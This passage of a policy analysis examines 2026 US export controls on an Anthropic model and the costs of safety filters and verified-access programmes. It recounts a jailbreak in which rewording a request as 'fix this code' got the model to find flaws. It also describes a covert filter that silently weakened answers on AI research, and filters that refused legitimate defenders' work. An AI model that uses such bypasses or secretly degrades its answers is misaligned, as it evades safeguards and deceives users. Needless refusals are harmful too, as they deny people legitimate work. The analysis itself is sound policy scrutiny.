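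The government's best reply would be to point to distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Some of the technology does escape this way, and Anthropic has itself accused Chinese companies of doing it. Harvard Law Review answers that the deemed-export rule does not cover the version of an ordinary program that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can reconstruct something like the source code from it. The comparison is fairly persuasive, although distilling a model may be easier than reconstructing a large program. Either way, the risk of distillation would be a better reason to limit customers who send millions of questions than to ban all customers.

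Legion, which has employees in Canada, sued in a Washington federal court on 23 June. It asked the court to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction against enforcement (The Next Web (2026)). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable and argued that the order went beyond what the 2018 act allows. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, so the government can argue that the court has nothing left to decide, as the government did in Bernstein's encryption case.

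Two Democratic and two Republican members of the House also sent Lutnick 12 questions about the process (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). They asked what evidence he had, whether other models had the same abilities, and whether the department had followed the consultation process that they said the 2018 act requires.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, answered some of this at a hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that no other department had reviewed the order, and that Kessler said an is-informed letter does not need the same review as a licence application. He insisted that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk, not on a phone call. The letter came less than a day after Amazon's warning, so any evaluation of the bypass itself must have been quick.

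### How designed licensing would differ

Other approaches to controlling models set out more of the process in advance. President Trump's 2 June executive order set up a voluntary review (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Amodei proposed a power to block unsafe models in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published days before the letter arrived. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their sale.

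| | 12 June letter | 2 June executive order | Amodei's proposal | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Commerce sees a risk that a model will reach foreign military intelligence | A model passes a classified threshold for hacking ability | A model passes a threshold of computing power | The Commission needs to check compliance or investigate a large-scale risk |
| Evidence required | None made public | Classified tests | Tests by a qualified third party | An evaluation by the Commission or its appointed experts |
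| Notice | 90 minutes, by Anthropic's account | Government access up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Not specified | The Commission may hold talks with the company first |
| Appeal | Licence application or lawsuit | None, but companies need not take part | Unspecified protection against arbitrary decisions | EU courts |
| Scope | Two models, all foreign nationals | Hacking ability, companies that volunteer | Hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research | General-purpose models on the EU market |

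The R Street Institute argues that the June letter imposed the mandatory licensing that the executive order disclaims. The letter clearly went against the spirit of the order. It is less clear that the two conflict legally, because the order says only that its section on model releases does not authorise mandatory licensing. The order does not stop officials from using other laws, and it gives companies no rights they could enforce in court.

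A review before release would not have dealt with what happened in June either. The government had already helped test Fable, and Amazon's researchers found the bypass anyway. Anthropic expects someone will eventually find a universal bypass for every model. A government therefore needs a standard for recalling a model as well as one for approving it.

Amodei's proposal would let the government recall a released model, but only after outside tests. Those tests might have shown within days that other models could do the same things. But the proposal has no emergency procedure for a danger that can't wait for them. Amodei also has an interest in the design, because a company that already pays for extensive testing loses less from a testing requirement than its rivals do, although smaller developers below the threshold would be exempt.

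The European system gives companies the clearest legal protection. The Commission can request changes, a restriction or a full recall, and can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 93 of the act requires a "serious and substantiated concern" before the Commission asks a company to reduce a large-scale risk. It does not state the same requirement for a recall, the harsher measure, so the courts may have to decide how much evidence a recall needs.

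Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are drafting a scale for rating how severe a bypass is, which could help to fill this gap. It would score how far the bypass takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the June bypass would score very low on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same things. These companies also sell the models, so a government would want someone else to do the scoring.

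### What the government has done since

There is still no published rule on when the government may switch a model off. An official told Axios in June that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they stay out of the voluntary review.

In September the White House announced another executive order and an agreement with AI companies. The vice president presented them as a way of working with the industry instead of regulating it (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). In October a new White House task force began a 120-day effort, ending about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. It told companies to report problems promptly but discussed no new laws or rules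 at its first official meeting (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). BIS's November rule covers remote use of chips but leaves open whether remote use of a model is an export.

In October Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a vice chair of the task force, defended export controls as a way to keep AI companies in line and cited the old limits on encryption as a precedent (Stan (2026), *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). Under the encryption rules, companies at least knew what key length they could export, even if officials changed the conditions without public comment. An AI company has no comparable figure to design for, because the threshold in the June executive order is classified and the June letter did not include one.

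The threat has already affected another company's customers. On 26 June OpenAI released its newest models only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Mayer Brown reports, without naming OpenAI, that the company limited the release at the government's request and called the restriction a short-term step. OpenAI had received no public order, so its other customers had nothing to challenge in court while they waited.

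## What do AI safety filters and verified access cost legitimate users?

When Anthropic restored Fable 5 in July 2026, it used a stricter filter to keep the public from using the model's hacking abilities. A filter is much less disruptive than a shutdown, because most requests still get through. Filters most hinder people whose lawful work looks like an attack, such as biologists and security researchers. Developers offer some of them fuller use of a model if they prove who they are and what they do, but the least restricted access goes to established organisations. The filters seem hard to get past, but there is very little evidence about how much harm they have prevented.

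### How a filter draws the line

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how the company builds a safety classifier. Staff write detailed rules about which content to allow or block, then use them to produce training examples for the classifier, which is a small AI system. If the classifier detects a blocked task while someone is using Fable, a less capable model from Anthropic's Opus line answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic calls this a fallback.

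The classifier is meant to block clearly harmful requests, such as one for a chain of software exploits, and dual-use ones, such as a search for security flaws. Anthropic also makes it block some requests that are very probably benign. It calls this a safety margin, and the margin is needed because classifiers make mistakes and people disguise what they want. With a wide margin, someone who gets slightly past the filter reaches only harmless material.

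The margin gets more expensive as it widens. Suppose a service receives a million biology requests a week, 100 of them harmful, and its classifier scores each request from 0 to 100 for how dangerous it looks. The developer chooses the score at which blocking starts. (These numbers are invented.)

| Blocking starts at | Harmful requests missed | Benign requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 30 | 1,000 |
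| 50 | 10 | 20,000 |
| 10 | 1 | 400,000 |

Lowering the line from 90 to 50 means blocking 950 more benign requests for each extra harmful one stopped, and lowering it from 50 to 10 means blocking about 42,000 more for each. As with checks on customers, whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm one missed request could do. A more accurate classifier could block fewer benign requests and miss fewer harmful ones, but it takes time to develop.

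A fallback to another model hurts users less than a refusal, because they lose only the difference in performance between the two models. But sometimes the filter stops the task altogether. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Fable 5 scored 17.1 percent and Opus 5 scored 26.9 percent, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Fable 5 got a zero on every task where its filters intervened, which probably explains part of the gap, but Anthropic does not say how many tasks were affected.

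In 2025 Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said the company was trying to "really narrowly target the most pernicious" misuses, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. Anthropic broadened its filters as its models improved. Its tests suggested that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon significant help that they could not find elsewhere.

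### What the Fable 5 figures measure

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with almost all biology requests blocked, including ordinary questions about symptoms and lab results. It has since published three figures about changes to the filters:

| Change in 2026 | Anthropic's figure | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| June, hacking filter | Blocks the technique Amazon reported in over 99 percent of cases | Other techniques, and how many more harmless coding requests it flags |
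| August, biology filter | About 85 percent fewer biology fallbacks | How common fallbacks were, and whether the filter misses more misuse |
| September, hacking filter for Fable 5.1 | About 60 percent fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool | How much of the fall comes from permitting more kinds of work |

All three figures come from the developer, and none is an error rate. If the August change reduced fallbacks from 1,000 to 150, an ordinary user would notice a large improvement, but neither number measures how many of the blocked requests were legitimate.

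Anthropic says it checked that the August filter still generally blocks harmful and dual-use research. If so, about 85 percent of the biology fallbacks in its tests were for requests that it now considers safe to answer. But in its September announcement, Anthropic describes the same figure as a reduction for benign questions about medicine and elementary biology. If the figure covers only those questions, the fall across all biology requests would be smaller.

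The 60 percent figure has a similar problem. Anthropic presents it both as fewer interventions and as fewer false positives, but part of the reduction came from a decision to let Fable 5.1 look for software flaws. The filter used to block that task on purpose, so allowing it changed the policy without making the filter more accurate. The June filter had also increased the number of harmless requests flagged, so the starting point was probably high.

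The September decision also makes the June shutdown harder to justify. The bypass that alarmed officials had mainly got Fable to identify software flaws, and three months later Anthropic let the public use a more capable model for that. Anthropic still prohibited writing code to exploit a flaw, which Fable had done once in Amazon's tests.

Some false alarms have nothing to do with what the user typed. Van de Meer (2026) points out in *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* that the filters also read files, search results and the model's memory of earlier conversations. Van de Meer, a German IT administrator, was working in Claude Code in September when a filter stopped Opus 5.5 and switched the session to Opus 4.8. According to the notice, the filters can flag work unrelated to cybersecurity.

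Professional biologists have lost the most. In August, Fable still redirected virology, toxicology and molecular design requests to Opus, and Anthropic said the model was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Fable 5.1 kept that restriction.

Anthropic's own results suggest what those researchers are missing. Anthropic asked Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser filters, to design proteins that bind to 12 chosen targets, a common first step in developing a drug. Two outside organisations tested the designs, and nearly half worked, compared with the 10 to 15 percent that Anthropic calls typical. Opus may be able to do some of this too, so a biologist who has only Opus may lose less than that comparison implies.

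### The filter that users could not see

Fable 5 also launched with a filter for cutting-edge AI development, such as building the systems that train large models. When the filter detected such a request, Fable gave a deliberately weakened answer without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed this in a paragraph of a 319-page document and estimated that the filter would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, as Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

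Researchers objected within hours. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "secret sabotage". Nathan Lambert, who works on open AI models, said Anthropic was undermining the tools he used for his work. Anthropic apologised the next day and said it would make the filter visible.

The harm is greater than the small share of affected traffic suggests. Anyone who works on AI systems and gets a poor answer has to wonder whether the model failed or a safeguard limited its answer. They could spend days on bad code or publish an unfair comparison between models. If the fallback is visible, they can at least use another tool. Website owners caught by Italy's football piracy blocks had the same difficulty, since nobody told them why their visitors had disappeared.

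Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives after the change. Its spokesperson explained only that the company was refining the classifiers to respond to new threats. A likely reason for the increase is that a visible block lets people learn which wordings fail and rephrase until one works, so the developer has to block more wordings. Users will also notice false positives that the secret filter would have hidden.

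Anthropic had originally argued that the filter avoided speeding up the developers most willing to break its terms. That justifies having a filter, but not hiding it. Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic could use its best model for frontier AI research while hindering everyone else. Anthropic's argument doesn't address that objection, and making the filter visible doesn't remove the advantage.

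### Who qualifies for verified access

Developers can reduce the burden of a broad filter on legitimate users by relaxing it for people they trust. In 2025, Anthropic was exempting some users from its filters after manually checking that their organisations were legitimate, followed Anthropic's policies and kept their systems secure.

Anthropic began Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders of important software, in April 2026 with about 50 organisations. In June it announced an expansion to roughly 200, according to *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026). By then the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

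A second programme takes applications from a much wider group. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the company's public models block most cybersecurity work, so many professionals have reason to apply. Since October the programme has had three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
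|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Investigating attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Tests on power grids, flight systems and bank transfers |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Main checks | Photo ID, sometimes a live selfie, and company details | Also staff background checks and proof of past work or expertise | Also a joint review with the US government |
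| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but running late | None |

An independent researcher can therefore get help confirming a flaw but not writing an exploit for it. A freelancer who registers a company could apply for the second tier if the company has recent public credit for discovering a flaw. Without that credit or a recognised accreditation, the company must be at least a year old and have two testers with professional certificates. These requirements are sensible signs of honesty, but they favour people who built a career before the filters existed.

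Students fare worse, because the free version of Claude is excluded and a student who wants to learn to write exploits has no client reports or certificates to submit. A university can apply as an organisation, but it would have to show that it has a professional testing team.

Small companies face further obstacles if they want to sell security services or products. Approval covers only a company's own systems, so a security firm needs a second approval to use Claude for its clients. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves. Most participants must also let Anthropic store their data, which is awkward for a firm that handles clients' confidential information.

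Biologists have waited longer. In August Anthropic said it was setting up a programme with the US government and had enrolled the first participants. The programme became the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives life-science professionals versions of Claude with fewer restrictions on biology. In September Mythos 5.1 was open only to some American organisations, though Anthropic was working with the government to include foreign ones. A small laboratory in Ghana or Peru may therefore depend for access on American officials who know nothing about it, as foreign users of Mythos 5 did in June.

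OpenAI has a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits* reports that OpenAI limited one model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to vetted users. The security company Escape, announcing that it had joined both developers' programmes, agreed that models should be cautious about helping to exploit a flaw. Escape had less reason to complain than a rejected applicant, however, and rejected applicants rarely publish announcements.

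Neither company seems to have published how many people applied, how many it turned down or how long they waited. Van de Meer got access after completing the application in a day, but one successful application doesn't show how the others fared. Anthropic's target times are much shorter than the 62 days BIS takes on average to process an export licence, but BIS reports its actual times to Congress. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, and it can withdraw access at its own discretion. Approved users may still run into blocks on work their tier allows.

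### Is a broad filter better than holding a model back?

Anthropic defends the launch filter by saying that the alternative would have delayed Fable 5 for everyone by "weeks or months". The claim is credible. In early June, about a week before the launch, CyberScoop reported that Anthropic would not release Mythos-class models to the public because it lacked good enough safeguards. The improved biology filter arrived 59 days after the launch. Holding the launch for it would have made programmers and lawyers wait about two months for a model whose biology skills they did not need.

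Biologists were no worse off than if Anthropic had withheld the model, since they had Opus either way. But they lost a great deal compared with a release under a narrower filter. Anthropic's argument compares the broad filter only with no release, so it doesn't show that the filter had to be so broad.

The argument also leaves out the risk that someone will defeat the filter and gain access they would not have had if the developer had withheld the model. Releasing early is therefore worthwhile only if the filter works.

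### What evidence is there that filters prevent misuse?

Most of the evidence comes from people who try to defeat the filters. Anthropic says that government testers called its safeguards on Fable 5 extraordinarily strong. It also says that tests of Fable 5.1, some by outside organisations, found no bypass of the most severe kind. Participants in an earlier reward programme had found one universal bypass by May 2025, and Anthropic fixed it.

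Such tests are harder to do well in biology. OpenAI says most people skilled at attacking models can't judge whether an answer about a pathogen is dangerous, and most biologists have little experience attacking models. It pairs people from the two groups for its most sophisticated tests.

Evidence about real attackers is thinner. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) describes a report Anthropic published in September 2026 on misuse between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, Anthropic's systems refused to help write a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic acknowledged that such research could also lead to better vaccines and treatments. The applicant may have been a dangerous person or an ordinary virologist, so the refusal could have been a false positive.

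Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts five biology cases and stresses that Anthropic blocked them without any law requiring it. Nobody has reported what the applicants did next, and they may have turned to another model.

The report contains almost no evidence about Fable's filters. Only one of its cases, a campaign to copy a model's abilities, involved Fable or Mythos models. That may be because the filters deterred attackers, but Fable was also available for only about two of the nine months the report covers. Anthropic selected the cases because they were notable, so they can't be used to estimate how common misuse is.

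Developers could provide better evidence fairly cheaply. Outside experts could review a random sample of blocked requests and estimate how many were innocent. They could also give two groups of volunteers a safe substitute for a dangerous task, one group with the filter and one without, and compare how far each gets. The review would measure the burden on lawful users and the experiment would measure part of the filter's benefit, though neither would measure how many real attackers gave up.

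Verified access can itself improve security if it helps defenders fix flaws before attackers find them. Anthropic (2026) said in October that Glasswing partners had found many flaws but had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

### The November pause

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the aim is for safety measures to keep up with the pace of development. Fable's broad filter was meant to avoid this kind of delay, which Anthropic has now chosen for its next models.

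Amodei also announced at the same time that Anthropic was delaying training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and make the model's behaviour more reliable (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He said that no particular incident had prompted the delay. Unlike the release pause, which affects who can use new models once they exist, the training delay affects when the next model will exist.

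The pause is some evidence that Anthropic takes the limits of its filters seriously, because a company normally loses sales by holding back a product. But Anthropic may not have expected to lose much. Its existing models stayed on sale, and its shares rose about 7 percent after the announcement, as Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. The company was also moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security work, which could shorten the pause.

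Ordinary users lose improvements they have not seen, so their loss is almost impossible to measure. The gap between them and verified users could also grow. In October Anthropic promised members of its cyber programme access to new models as they appear, and the November pause covers only general release. If Anthropic keeps that promise, a large security firm could get the next model months before a freelancer who does the same work.

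## Where does the historical record apply to AI, and where does it not?

Many critics of the June 2026 order against Anthropic compared it to the encryption controls of the 1990s. Katie Moussouris, who had read Amazon's report, explains in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that Fable refused to review code for security problems but complied when researchers asked it to "fix this code". She joked about printing those three words on a T-shirt and labelling it a munition, as opponents of the encryption controls had done with the source code for RSA.

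People compare AI to encryption to argue that controls on AI will fail as the encryption controls did. In a sponsored post published by ISACA, a professional body for IT auditors, the firm QA says the United States lost because nobody can control the export of mathematics. The argument has three premises: people can copy the controlled item, foreign suppliers offer substitutes, and defenders need it as much as attackers do. All three were largely true of encryption software. But the encryption controls probably delayed strong encryption in mass-market products by several years, so even if AI closely resembled encryption, that would not prove that AI controls achieve nothing.

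How close the match is depends on what the government controls:

| | Chips | Closed models served online | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can users copy it? | No | Not directly, but thieves might | Yes |
| Are there foreign substitutes? | Weaker ones, in short supply | Yes, some months later | Yes, many are foreign already |
| Do defenders need it? | Mostly indirectly | Yes | Yes, especially when closed models refuse |

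### Why chips are easier to control than software

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, identified four properties that make computing hardware governable. Outsiders can detect it, because training a leading model takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. Sellers can exclude a buyer from a physical object. Officials can measure how much of it someone has. And very few companies make it, with one Dutch firm, ASML, supplying all the machines that print the most advanced chips. Trained models score much worse:

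| Property | Hardware, 2024 score | Trained model, 2024 score | What has changed for hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Large data centres are still conspicuous, but smuggled chips are hard to find |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Barred buyers have smuggled chips or rented them abroad |
| Quantifiable | High | Low | Chips are as easy to count, but the count says less about what a model can do |
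| Few suppliers | High | High | Little |

The most serious change is in how capable a model a given number of chips can train. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a model takes 100,000 chips to train today, training one of equal ability in two years would take about 11,000 chips at the slow end of that range and 28 at the fast end. A limit on large clusters would still restrict the model if it needed 11,000 chips, but not if it needed 28.

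Developers can also improve a model without a large training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that letting a model work longer on each problem can make it more capable, and that a threshold based on training does not count this extra computation. Fine-tuning, or further training for a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1 percent of the computing power of the original run.

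Chips are physical goods, so encryption is a poor precedent for controlling them. A closer one is CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* concludes that CoCom worked "for all intents and purposes", although policymakers complained throughout that it did not. The Soviet economy had many other problems, so it is hard to tell how much of its technological lag CoCom caused. Still, leaks and complaints about enforcement do not prove that a control on hardware has failed.

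The premise about defenders is also weaker for chips. A limit on chip sales to China does not stop an American hospital from using the model it needs to check its software. The burden falls on defenders in the restricted countries.

### Closed models can be switched off, but not for long enough

The 1990s authorities could not recall Zimmermann's encryption program once people abroad had copies. Anthropic's customers never had a copy of Fable, so the company could withdraw it worldwide in one evening. QA's post treats this as the main difference between the two cases.

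A closed model can be controlled only while its developer keeps the weights from being stolen. Barnett puts the weights of the largest open models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls protecting weights from the most capable attackers one of the hardest problems in AI security, and warns that a thief could remove the safeguards and pass the model on.

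Substitutes are a more immediate problem. The UK AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

A later test suggests that open models are still incomplete substitutes. The British institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested models on 41 flaws in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the best American models averaged 76.2 percent and Kimi K3, the strongest open model tested, was far behind. This result is compatible with the earlier one, because a few months can make a large difference when models are improving quickly. Kimi K3 also complied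 with requests to help develop attacks, so an attacker may prefer it to a better model that refuses.

The need for defensive use is clearest in cybersecurity. Moussouris argues that Fable answered the researchers' requests because the requests were defensive, and that no developer can remove a model's ability to find and fix flaws without making it worse at repairing software. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face staff asked commercial models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The models refused because the records contained real attack commands, so the staff finished the work with GLM-5.2 on their own machines. This is a direct example of a safeguard delaying a victim, though one incident can't establish how often that happens.

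### Downloadable weights are the closest match to encryption

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, change it and pass it on. Chip limits may slow the training of future models, but as Commey points out, they cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing one it has already trained. *Sovereign by necessity?* explains that the short-lived American control on weights, part of the January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, covered only closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

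Safeguards also give little protection once the weights are public. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites experiments in which researchers undid the safety training of both a downloadable model and a closed one by fine-tuning them. Fine-tuning the closed model took only ten examples and cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's paid service. Keeping weights private is therefore not enough to protect the safeguards if customers can fine-tune the model.

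Unlike the encryption program PGP, which ran easily on a 1990s computer, the largest AI models need expensive hardware. Kimi K3's developer recommends at least 64 AI chips. That rules out a hobbyist with a laptop, but anyone able to rent the chips would pay about $190 an hour, assuming $3 per chip an hour. Smaller models run on a single computer.

Some critics go further and say that American controls speed up the spread of foreign models. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, describe the Chinese company Z.ai's release of GLM-5.2 the day after the June order as a response to it. The order may have influenced the marketing, but training such a model takes much longer than a day. Their better evidence is that Chinese open models rose from under 2 percent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models, in late 2024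 to about 61 percent of usage among its top models in 2026. Low prices could explain much of that rise, and OpenRouter's users are unusually willing to switch models.

### Why a graver danger could justify more collateral harm

A football league can lose only so much to piracy, which limits the value of even a perfect block. Advocates of AI controls worry about harm that has no comparable limit. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who opposes strict controls, sets out their reasoning fairly in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. They argue that AI could make it much easier to attack power grids or release new pathogens, that some people would certainly try, that nobody can reliably stop them today, and that one success might kill millions.

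*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares AI chips to the ingredients of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and says export controls have helped keep catastrophes from those weapons rare. On this view, even a leaky control is worthwhile if it stops a few attempts. The paper also cites a correlation of over 95 percent between the computing power used on a model and its performance on standard tests.

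Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that once someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model, no government could prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. Inspectors would then have to watch even small groups of chips that could run it. Barnett therefore wants governments to track chips now, while chip production is concentrated, so that they could halt dangerous training later.

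Barnett says that keeping this option open would be a relatively small burden today. Using it would be a much larger one, because the full plan would ban training above a set size and restrict research that makes AI generally more capable, perhaps with regular interviews of researchers. The encryption rules left academics unsure whether they could teach foreign students, and this plan would restrict much more ordinary research.

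### The replies

Critics dispute how likely a catastrophe is. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* that a biological attack requires materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, and that governments can make those harder to get. They point out that, for years, automated tools have found software flaws faster than people can. Anyone could download those tools, and they became a standard part of defence. These are good reasons to doubt that information alone leads to disaster, but neither the critics nor the advocates of controls give a probability of catastrophe.

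Substitution reduces the benefit of controls even if the danger is real. Toner distinguishes controls on the most advanced models of the day from controls on a fixed ability, such as helping a novice to engineer smallpox. Staying at the frontier costs more each year, but matching any past model quickly gets cheaper. Toner compares this to a world in which the uranium needed for a bomb shrank every year, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land. Computing power can predict which model is best today even as yesterday's best model gets cheaper to match, so the 95 percent correlation does not contradict this argument.

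Controls can also delay defenders more than attackers. In Commey's mathematical model, this happens whenever skilled attackers find substitutes for a restricted AI model faster than defenders do. The basic version assumes that skilled attackers take 1.05 years on average and defenders 1.43 years. After one year, 61 percent of the skilled attackers would have a substitute, but only 50 percent of the defenders would. Commey chose these rates for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones. Release is not always the better choice under these assumptions, because publishing an AI model also helps unskilled attackers who could not have found a substitute.

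### A break-even calculation

A simple formula combines these arguments. A control is worth its cost when:

yearly chance of the catastrophe × size of the loss × share of the loss prevented > yearly cost to lawful users

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a control costs lawful users $1 billion a year and would prevent 10 percent of the loss from a $1 trillion catastrophe, or $100 billion. The control is worth its cost if the yearly chance of the catastrophe without it is above 1 percent ($1 billion ÷ $100 billion). If substitutes reduce the share of the loss prevented to 1 percent, that chance has to be above 10 percent.

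| Yearly cost to lawful users | Loss prevented | Loss added by weaker defence | Break-even yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 10% | None | 1% |
| $1 billion | 1% | None | 10% |
| $3 billion | 10% | None | 3% |
| $1 billion | 10% | 4% | 1.7% |
| $1 billion | 10% | 10% or more | None |

A 1 percent yearly chance of disaster means about a 10 percent chance over ten years, an estimate many people who worry about AI would accept. At 10 percent a year, the ten-year chance is 65 percent, a much stronger claim. So the argument about substitutes can matter as much as the argument about how likely a disaster is.

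The last row matters most for controls on closed models. If taking a model away from defenders adds as much risk as taking it away from attackers removes, the control is never worthwhile, however likely the catastrophe is. A more serious danger then makes the control worse, because the defence it weakens matters more.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula can justify almost anything if the loss is large enough. If the loss is $1,000 trillion, a $1 billion control that prevents 1 percent of it is justified even when the yearly chance of the loss is only 1 in 10,000, and nobody can estimate a chance that small reliably. Anyone who relies on such a large loss must also count small chances that the control makes things worse.

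Rights are hard to value in dollars. GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the Sastry paper, warns that governments could use control over computing to infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian regimes. Sastry and colleagues would therefore exempt small-scale computing, protect privacy and review the controls regularly. Kapoor and Narayanan object that restrictions on companies burden people who did not cause the harm, and that emergency orders bypass the usual democratic checks.

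A total also doesn't show who pays. If 100 million users split a $1 billion cost equally, each loses $10. If 10,000 small firms split it equally, each loses $100,000 and some will close. Gomes expects limits on downloadable models to fall hardest on poorer countries, many of which lack the hardware to train their own. A study Gomes cites found that only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those offer the chips that AI needs.

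Of the things the historical record omits, the value of delay most favours controls. Toner calls the period between a dangerous ability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". Governments could use it to help power companies secure their systems, screen orders for synthetic DNA or stockpile protective equipment. A control that only delays an attack can therefore prevent it if defences improve in the meantime. Crellin (2026) reports in *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats* that more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, said in a letter in August 2026 that there was a "limited window" to strengthen defences. Some signatories sell AI or security products, but Toner made much the same argument without their commercial interest.

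In Commey's model, early access to an AI system gives defenders a real head start only if they install protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders need six months on average to install protection and attackers need 1.05 years to find a substitute, a six-month head start succeeds about 52 percent of the time. Finding flaws faster would not raise that figure much if repairs are the slowest step, as they seemed to be for the flaws that Anthropic reported to open-source projects.

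### What advocates and critics would accept

The two sides disagree less about temporary controls than the encryption comparison suggests. Toner supports limited efforts to delay the spread of dangerous abilities, and thinks chip controls are much more realistic for restricting who can train frontier models than for stopping terrorists. Kapoor and Narayanan call chip controls a modest intervention and accept that restricting advanced models might help in the short run. Even the signers of the open letter against the June order, described in Defense One's *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s AI model* (2026), did not oppose all regulation. They asked for public rule-making, time to fix problems and restrictions only to the "minimal extent necessary".

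William Reinsch, a former head of US export administration, is pessimistic about both strict and loose controls. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, he writes that strict controls on technologies including encryption, night-vision equipment and communications satellites pushed buyers towards alternatives. He also expects loose controls to let American technology reach China and Russia, and he doubts that any technical safeguard will be permanent. He would prefer the United States to innovate faster, but that would not help if the danger comes from the technology itself.

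Toner and Barnett differ most over the risk that AI systems could themselves cause human extinction, which Barnett fears in addition to misuse by people. Toner's case for adaptation concerns misuse, and societies have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools. She says her argument does not cover the extinction risk, and she is much less confident that adaptation would work against it. The history of encryption, piracy and spyware offers little guidance on that risk either, because the harm in those cases came from people.
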